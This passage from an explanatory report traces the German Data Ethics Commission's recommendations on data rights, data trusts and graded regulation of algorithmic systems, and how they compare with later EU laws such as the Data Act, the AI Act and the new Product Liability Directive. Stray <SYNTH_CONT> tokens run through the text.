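- Manufacturers would have to build in privacy protection themselves, and icons on devices would help buyers to compare them.
- Companies would get more protection for their own data, since a rival could piece together their internal operations from scattered records.

Kelber explained that an icon could show at a glance whether a device has a microphone and sends recordings to its maker. Bitkom liked icons for online services but objected to compulsory ones on devices, because it considered devices too varied for uniform symbols.

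### Research, anonymisation and data trusts

The Commission sees "enormous potential" in research that serves the public. The GDPR already favours such research, but scientists can't always tell how far they may reuse data collected for another purpose, or whether product development counts as research. In Recommendations 16 and 17, the Commission calls for clarification and for more uniform rules across the German states and the EU. Bitkom cited Bavaria's hospital law as an example, which still had rules on microfilming patient records and allowed hospitals to use only other hospitals as outside processors of clinical data.

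In recommendation 18, the Commission suggests new forms of consent for sensitive data, such as "meta consent", in which people decide in advance how they want researchers to ask them about future studies. In recommendation 19, it supports a healthcare system that learns from everyday treatment data, but wants stronger protection against discrimination and suggests banning uses outside a defined range.

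Anonymisation could avoid some of these problems, because data protection law does not apply to data that no longer identify anyone. But it is hard to tell when data have been anonymised well enough. Recommendation 20 therefore proposes a technical standard, with a legal presumption that data meeting it are no longer personal. Re-identifying people from anonymised data without a narrowly defined reason would be a crime.

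Kelber added that authorities should be able to rebut the presumption if technology makes the standard obsolete, and that standards should have expiry dates. Data that a network operator needs for a few hours carry less risk than data kept with biological samples for thirty years. He admitted that the new crime would be hard to prove.

Recommendation 21 concerns data trusts, which are services that manage data or consent on a person's behalf. They range from dashboards for privacy settings to services that make the decisions for the person. They could spare people repeated cookie banners and help researchers find willing participants. But a trustee who earns more by releasing more data has a reason to act against the client's interests, which Kelber called a nightmare. The Commission wants EU rules that protect clients and funding for research into these services. Bitkom welcomed the idea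 and asked legislators to build on existing products.

The GDPR also lets people move data they have provided from one service to another. In recommendation 22, the Commission advises against extending this right to other data or to real-time transfers until someone has studied its effect on the market, since large companies might gain most.

Recommendation 23 is bolder, suggesting that messenger services and social networks might have to work with competitors' products, with stricter duties for companies with larger market shares. The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 now requires the largest messenger services to let smaller ones connect to them on request, but it doesn't require this of social networks.

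### Should companies have to share?

The Commission first warns that better access to non-personal data mainly helps companies that already have large stores of data and the skills to use them. Recommendations 25 and 28 therefore propose practical support, including model contracts and an ombudsman's office for disputes. Recommendation 32 proposes standard licences for government data to prevent uses that harm the public, increase the power of the largest companies or make taxpayers pay twice.

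On the day the report was published, Bitkom (2019) demanded that duties to provide data remain the exception. Its president, Achim Berg, warned that German companies would be handing their valuable data to foreign competitors. The association thought existing law was sufficient and wanted access to data to depend on voluntary contracts.

The Commission had said much the same about a general duty to share data, as Bitkom acknowledged. In recommendation 33, it puts voluntary sharing first, with incentives such as tax breaks or advantages in public procurement, and treats statutory access as a fallback. Under recommendation 34, any access right should ideally be limited to a single sector, such as energy or mobility, and introduced only after a full impact assessment. The Commission is equally cautious in recommendation 35 about making companies share data with the state for public purposes.

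Whether contracts are enough when one side is much stronger remains in dispute. Bitkom's *Datenhoheit und Datennutzung in der Landwirtschaft* (2019) proposes that farmers and machine makers settle access through contracts and standard terms, which farmers must be able to understand. Bitkom also opposed stricter control of standard terms. The Commission has the better argument here, because a clear contract does little for a farmer who can't go elsewhere and has to accept the terms.

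### What followed in Germany

In February 2021 the federal government sent parliament its data strategy (Bundesregierung, 2021). The subtitle calls it an innovation strategy for social progress and sustainable growth, and the opening chapters cover access to data and growth before responsibility and trust. By putting access and growth first, the strategy is closer to recommendations 16 to 35 than to the restrictions in 1 to 15. But most governments would want growth from data even without an ethics commission, so the resemblance is weak evidence of influence.

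The German government also answered a parliamentary question from the right-wing AfD about the Commission and data policy. It does not seem to have published a full account of which of the 75 recommendations it carried out. The closest equivalent is the *Evaluierung* (2021) by the consumer federation vzbv, which assessed how the government and the European Commission had implemented individual recommendations after two years. vzbv had a seat on the panel, so it was judging the implementation of proposals it had helped write.

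### The EU's two data laws

The Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, regulates companies that act as intermediaries between people or firms with data and those who want to use the data. An intermediary must notify an authority, run the service through a separate legal entity and refrain from using the data for its own purposes. These rules closely match the protection the Commission wanted for clients of data trusts. Kelber had also wanted to require controllers to cooperate with such services, perhaps starting with social networks, but the act contains no such duty.

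Germany was slow to adapt its own law. The bill to implement the act was still on a Bundestag committee's agenda in March 2026 (Deutscher Bundestag, *23. Sitzung des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung*, 2026).

The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, goes further than the Commission did. Anyone who owns, rents or leases a connected product can obtain the readily available data from its use, free of charge and, where feasible, in real time. They can also have the data sent to someone else. The farmer with the leased harvester would no longer need to argue the five factors to get the yield data, although the manufacturer could still protect trade secrets.

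The Data Ethics Commission's proposals and the EU's Data Act both start from the idea that people can reuse the same dataset for many purposes. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)68* (2023) reproduces the opening recital, where this idea appears. The act also restricts unfair terms that one business imposes on another, an option the Data Ethics Commission had raised. But it wanted any access rights to be created sector by sector, whereas the EU created one for connected products in general.

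Influence is also documented, but it came through the model rules. The European Law Institute described its draft, including the part on data rights, in a response to the European Commission's consultation on data strategy, and named Wendehorst as one of the two reporters. Weise and colleagues say that this and later contacts led the Data Act to reflect the approach in Articles 3 and 4. They are describing their own project's success, and they do not say that the German Opinion played a part. By their account, the Opinion and the Data Act drew on the same source.

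German companies also needed to know who would enforce the Data Act. In a statement giving the digital industry's view of the implementing bill, Sueme (2026) welcomed the decision to name only the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator. The Commission had considered a single federal data protection authority for much the same reason, to get consistent decisions.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to revise both laws as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify digital regulation. The part on AI took effect in July 2026, but it is unclear whether the separate proposal on data has become law. As drafted, it would repeal the Data Governance Act and move a lighter version of its rules into the Data Act. Intermediaries would no longer have to register, which would weaken the safeguards that the German panel thought data trusts needed. Companies would have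 to give data to public bodies only in public emergencies, and manufacturers would gain a further ground for withholding trade secrets. These last two changes would bring the Data Act closer to the panel's caution about compulsory sharing.

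## What does the half on algorithmic systems recommend, and what came of it?

If a robot injures a warehouse worker but holds no data about them, data rights do little to help the worker. In Recommendation 44, the Data Ethics Commission lists assets, ownership, bodily integrity and discrimination as areas where a system can cause this kind of harm.

*Stellungnahme Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission* (2020), the 46-page version of the reply from the digital industry association Bitkom, argues that the GDPR already protects all of people's rights and freedoms, and that the Opinion offers too little evidence of harm from non-personal data. The GDPR argument doesn't help the warehouse worker. Product safety law would have been a better example, because it already covers some of these cases.

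### Who decides, the clerk or the machine?

The Commission distinguishes three degrees of machine involvement in a decision. The executive summary defines them without a worked example, so imagine that a woman applies to her bank for a car loan:

- In an algorithm-based decision, a clerk reads her payslips, talks to her and looks at a computed estimate of her chance of repaying. The clerk then decides.
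- In an algorithm-driven decision, the clerk still signs, but the screen shows "reject", the bank allows five minutes per case and anyone who overrules the software must justify it to a manager. The output restricts the clerk's real freedom to decide.
- In an algorithm-determined decision, she applies on the bank's website and the system refuses her within seconds. No human considers her case.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which on a plain reading covers only the website refusal. In Recommendation 52, the Commission says the other two kinds of decision can affect people almost as much. It wants safeguards for them too, and would replace the article's general prohibition with more flexible, risk-based rules.

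Nobody can tell from the code alone whether a bank's lending decision is algorithm-based or algorithm-driven, because the difference lies in the bank's routines. *Praxisbericht Human in the Loop im Feld Kreditvergabe* (2025), a field report on lending from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, supports this. It finds that front-desk staff and risk analysts play different parts in the decision, and that how they treat the software depends on how well they understand it and how their employer handles mistakes.

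The Commission sets eight requirements for all such systems:

- human-centred design, which gives priority to people's rights, basic needs and well-being
- compatibility with core social values, including democracy and fair competition
- sustainability, which includes preserving human skills
- quality and performance
- robustness and security
- as little bias and discrimination as possible
- transparency, so that users can control the system and the people affected can challenge its decisions
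- clear accountability, including liability

### The five levels

How strictly the law should enforce these requirements depends on a system's criticality, meaning its potential for harm. The Data Ethics Commission judges criticality by the likelihood and severity of harm. Severity depends on the rights at stake, the damage to each person, the number of people affected and the damage to society, which can exceed the sum of the individual losses. Likelihood depends partly on the machine's role in the decision and on whether anyone can reverse the effects. It can also matter whether the operator is a public authority or has great market power.

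| Level | Potential for harm | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | No special measures |
| 2 | Some | Measures such as a published risk assessment, transparency duties and checks after launch |
| 3 | Regular or significant | In addition, possible licensing before use |
| 4 | Serious | In addition, stricter oversight, possibly with publication of the factors and their weights, and a live interface for the authorities |
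| 5 | Untenable | Full or partial ban |

In FIfF-Kommunikation, Marit Hansen contrasts a spam filter, which she considers less critical, with systems that can endanger people's lives or physical safety. An example is software that sets the dose of an insulin pump. It may make mistakes no more often than the filter, but a wrong dose can kill before anyone notices, whereas a user can recover a message from the spam folder the next day. The filter would become more critical if a large employer used it to delete job applications unread.

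The executive summary assigns no applications to levels, but Bitkom cites two examples from the full version. The algorithm in a drinks machine belongs to Level 1, while non-personalised online prices that follow supply and demand just reach Level 2 because they might hide discrimination. *A.I. Regulation Is Coming Soon. Here's What the Future May Hold* (Meyer, 2019), a report for Fortune magazine, gives personalised prices as an example of significant harm and killer robots as a candidate for a ban.

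The loan software is harder to assign to a level. A wrong refusal costs the applicant money, not health, and she can try another bank. But the software may discriminate against thousands of people, and if all banks buy the same score, her next application will fail too. The software could be Level 2 or Level 3, and at Level 3 the bank might need a licence.

In Recommendation 37, the Commission asks the legislature to develop a test with criteria for making that choice, but the executive summary does not say whether the operator, an authority or the legislature itself would apply it to a particular system. Christian Grimme, an information systems researcher in Münster, asked the Science Media Center's readers who would set the levels and whether the process would be democratically legitimate. He also wondered whether inspectors of a learning system should examine the algorithm or its data.

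The research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, which Meyer quotes, expected several of the thousands of existing systems to fall between categories. Bitkom could not see how to separate "significant" from "serious" harm, or a full ban from a partial one. It added that unless systems that keep learning were inspected continuously, only "locked" algorithms could get a licence. These gaps are serious because a company must know its system's level before it can know its duties.

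### Rules and supervisors

Recommendation 43 calls for an EU regulation that sets general requirements for algorithmic systems across all sectors. More specific EU and national laws would adapt these requirements to fields such as medicine or finance.

From Level 2 upwards, operators would have to disclose when and to what extent they use an algorithmic system (Recommendation 45) and publish a risk assessment (49). The assessment would cover the data, the model's logic and its error rates, including those for particular groups. The bank might have to reveal, for example, that its software wrongly rejects self-employed people twice as often as employees. In certain cases, operators would have to give the person affected an individual explanation (47). Journalists and researchers could get access to some information about systems that affect society (48).

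Bitkom doubted that a general label would help anyone. People who get what they asked for have little reason to care whether a machine was involved, so Bitkom suggested informing people who are disadvantaged by an automated decision and perhaps giving them a right to a manual review. This would help the loan applicant more than a label alone, but it would not help outsiders discover a pattern of discrimination, which is one purpose of publishing error rates.

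Existing authorities for each sector would do most of the supervising. Recommendation 56 adds a national centre of competence to support them with technical and legal expertise. Companies with critical systems would have to appoint a contact person (61), and competitors and consumer associations could go to court without waiting for an authority to act (64).

### Platforms, the state and liability

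Media intermediaries, such as social networks and search engines, select what people read. In Recommendation 65, the commission asks the government to examine measures against the largest of them, up to licensing. Recommendation 66 would require these gatekeepers to offer users, at least as an option, a balanced selection that reflects a range of opinions. In Recommendation 67, the commission suggests milder duties for all intermediaries, including labeling social bots (automated accounts that post on networks).

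Grimme told the Science Media Center that bot labels made little sense, because platforms can delete the dangerous bots they recognise and can't label the ones they miss. That would leave only harmless bots to label. The German states nevertheless included a labelling duty in their 2020 Media Treaty.

Matthias Kettemann, a researcher in Hamburg, praised the report but objected to a passage in the full version that would stop networks from permanently deleting lawful posts just for breaking the network's own rules. He said this would force a network for cat lovers to allow pictures of dogs.

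The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. This requirement is weaker than Recommendation 66, since a chronological feed can be as one-sided as a personalised one. It is closer to the milder alternative Bitkom had suggested.

Recommendations 68 to 70 concern the state, which must use the best available technology but also set an example. The Commission considers the state's use of algorithmic systems particularly sensitive and wants a comprehensive risk assessment in every case. It would let courts and legislatures use such systems only for peripheral tasks. Tobias Matzner, the Paderborn professor consulted by the Science Media Center, agreed, arguing that judges need social and historical knowledge as well as rules.

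The Commission sees enormous potential for automation in public administration, especially in benefits and services, and wants parliament to allow more of it. It considers too restrictive Section 35a of the Administrative Procedures Act, which permits fully automated decisions only where a specific law allows them and the authority has no discretion. Authorities would still have to give reasons for each decision, which may rule out overly complex systems.

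Besides rejecting legal personality for machines, the Commission makes three recommendations on liability. It calls for a thorough review of the law (Recommendation 72) and expects changes to the EU's Product Liability Directive of 1985 (Recommendation 75). Recommendation 74 covers operators who use a machine in place of an employee. Under Section 278 of the German Civil Code, a bank is liable to its customers for the fault of a clerk who checks their credit. The Commission wants the bank to be liable to at least the same extent when an autonomous system does the checking. A court would still need a way to decide what counts as "fault" in a machine, perhaps by asking whether a careful clerk would have made the same mistake.

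### Would the rules stifle innovation?

eco (2019), the association of the internet industry, responded on publication day with a press release about "regulatory fantasies". Its chair, Oliver Süme, argued that algorithms are the basis of digital transformation, so a general regulation would slow all of it down. eco saw no need for compulsory labels on services such as chatbots and pointed to self-regulation, including its own complaints office for illegal content. Eline Chivot of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that usually defends the technology industry, told Meyer that EU rules on the German model would be a blueprint for failure in the digital economy.

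In the short version of its reply, Bitkom (2020) warned that broad regulation could undermine the government's own strategy for promoting AI, and it thought the Opinion included too little about benefits. The long version argues more convincingly that nobody can judge an algorithm's potential for harm without knowing how people would decide without it. Loan officers have prejudices too, and software can reveal them. The five levels measure the harm a system could do, not whether it does more or less harm than the person it replaces. A regulator could therefore burden a system that makes lending fairer.

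Some of Bitkom's other objections are weaker. It complained that the scheme seemed to ignore the probability of harm, although this is one of the two factors in the Commission's definition of criticality. It also said that even a vending machine would need regulation, although the Opinion uses a drinks machine to illustrate the level that needs none. Bitkom proposed instead that the law permit harmless uses, ban critical ones, and allow everything in between if companies took adequate precautions. That proposal would face the same difficulty over who classifies each use.

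The Commission graded the rules because it held that requirements should rise with the potential for harm. Wendehorst (2021) said in a lecture in Trier, *The Commission's Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act*, that most algorithmic systems therefore need no regulation at all. This answers eco's charge that the Commission wanted to regulate algorithms as such. Hansen told Meyer that rules also help companies, because they then know what guarantees to demand from suppliers. Bitkom's worry about cost remains, since risk assessments begin at Level 2 and are relatively more expensive for small firms.

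The academics who spoke to the Science Media Center were mostly favourable. Anne Riechert, a professor of data protection law in Frankfurt, called the levels a sensible and detailed concept for practice. Kettemann thought the graded oversight was innovative and important, but feared that an EU regulation for all sectors would remain very abstract. Matzner supported the approach but doubted that five simple levels could capture so much complexity. He noted that the Commission itself had added special requirements for courts and media intermediaries.

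### From the White Paper to the AI Act

Three weeks after the Opinion's publication, Feigelson, Pastore and colleagues (2019), in *German Report May Be Road Map For Future AI Regulation*, described it as the first big indicator of where the law might go. In its White Paper on AI of February 2020, the European Commission cited the Opinion's five levels, which range from no regulation for the most innocuous systems to a ban on the most dangerous, but did not adopt them. It listed them with a Danish data ethics seal and a Maltese certification scheme as signs that national rules might fragment the single market. As Hoffmann explains in *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission proposed binding requirements only for high-risk applications and voluntary ones for the rest. In April 2020 the consumer federation vzbv (2020) found that the German and EU plans still lacked points essential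 for consumers.

The AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024, comes closer to the Opinion. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Kritikalität von KI-Systemen*, a paper from a German AI network, also finds the idea of criticality in the proposal. The Act is usually described as having four categories. It bans some practices, such as manipulation that causes significant harm. It imposes strict duties on high-risk systems, including risk management, logging and human oversight. Chatbots and some other systems must meet transparency rules, and the Act leaves most of the rest alone. The duty to tell people they are dealing with a chatbot, which eco had opposed, matches part of Recommendation 45.

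The EU legislature itself decided which uses count as high-risk, and its list includes credit scoring, recruitment and border control. Providers can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, unless the system profiles people. The list gives companies more certainty than a general test, but someone has to update it when new dangers appear.

Wendehorst welcomed the 2021 proposal overall but warned that it differed from the Opinion in important ways, despite using a similar pyramid in similar colours. She criticised the lack of a right to an explanation for the people affected, of individual rights and of private enforcement. The proposal also let most providers certify their own systems, whereas the Opinion recommended that authorities license or check systems from Level 3 upwards.

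Parliament and the member states later addressed several of her points. The final Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions and lets consumer associations sue. However, most of the listed uses still require only self-certification, and the Act has nothing like the live interface of Level 4. It also lets judges use AI to research and interpret the law, which it classes as a high-risk use, whereas the Commission would have allowed AI only for peripheral tasks.

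Ruschemeier and Bareis, in *Searching for Harmonised Rules*, call the Act the first legally binding horizontal regulation on AI. It covers only AI, whereas the Opinion covers all algorithmic systems. In 2021 Wendehorst considered the proposed definition of AI extremely broad, but legislators later narrowed it, and the final Act excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. HIIG reports that such rule-based systems still dominate lending decisions, so the Act may not apply when a fixed points table rejects a loan applicant, even though credit scoring is on its list of high-risk uses.

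The Act goes further than the Opinion by regulating general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Their makers must document them and publish a summary of the training material. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. The Opinion's five levels apply to an application in its setting, so a model that can write poems or sort loan files has no level until someone puts it to use. In 2020 Bitkom objected that developers often build an algorithm for one purpose and later combine it with others in an entirely new context. The association saw this as a reason to be cautious about regulation, but the EU decided to regulate models as well as their applications.

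The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. Most high-risk duties were due to follow in August 2026, but the AI part of the Digital Omnibus postponed them. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. The duties for credit scoring will therefore start eight years after the Opinion was published.

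### Credit scores, defective software and supervision

The EU Court of Justice ruled sooner on credit scoring. A German bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's largest credit agency. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weighting of the factors secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

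The court extended the prohibition in Article 22 to a common kind of decision that the Opinion would call algorithm-driven, and left in place the exceptions for contracts, specific laws and explicit consent. Recommendation 52 had proposed protecting people in such cases through flexible rules instead of the prohibition. Judges now have to decide when a clerk relies on a score "strongly", which is much the same problem as separating algorithm-driven from algorithm-based decisions.

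The EU replaced the Product Liability Directive in 2024, as the commission had expected in Recommendation 75. The new directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so its maker is liable for injuries caused by a defect even if the maker was not at fault. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and may presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Bitkom had seen no serious gaps in the existing law and opposed general strict liability for algorithmic systems.

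Member states must transpose the directive by 9 December 2026. Germany's justice ministry published a draft in September 2025 that would replace the Product Liability Act of 1989. The directive does not do what Recommendation 74 proposed. It is aimed mainly at manufacturers and does not compensate for purely financial loss, so it would not help the bank's rejected customer. The European Commission also proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but dropped it in 2025.

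Germany's plans for supervising AI follow Recommendations 55 and 56 fairly closely. The country missed the EU's August 2025 deadline for naming its authorities. Under the draft law the digital ministry presented the following month, existing authorities would keep the products and sectors they already supervise, and the federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, would take most of the rest. The Bundesnetzagentur would also house a coordination and competence centre to support the other authorities. The financial regulator, BaFin, would supervise the bank's loan software if the software counts as AI.
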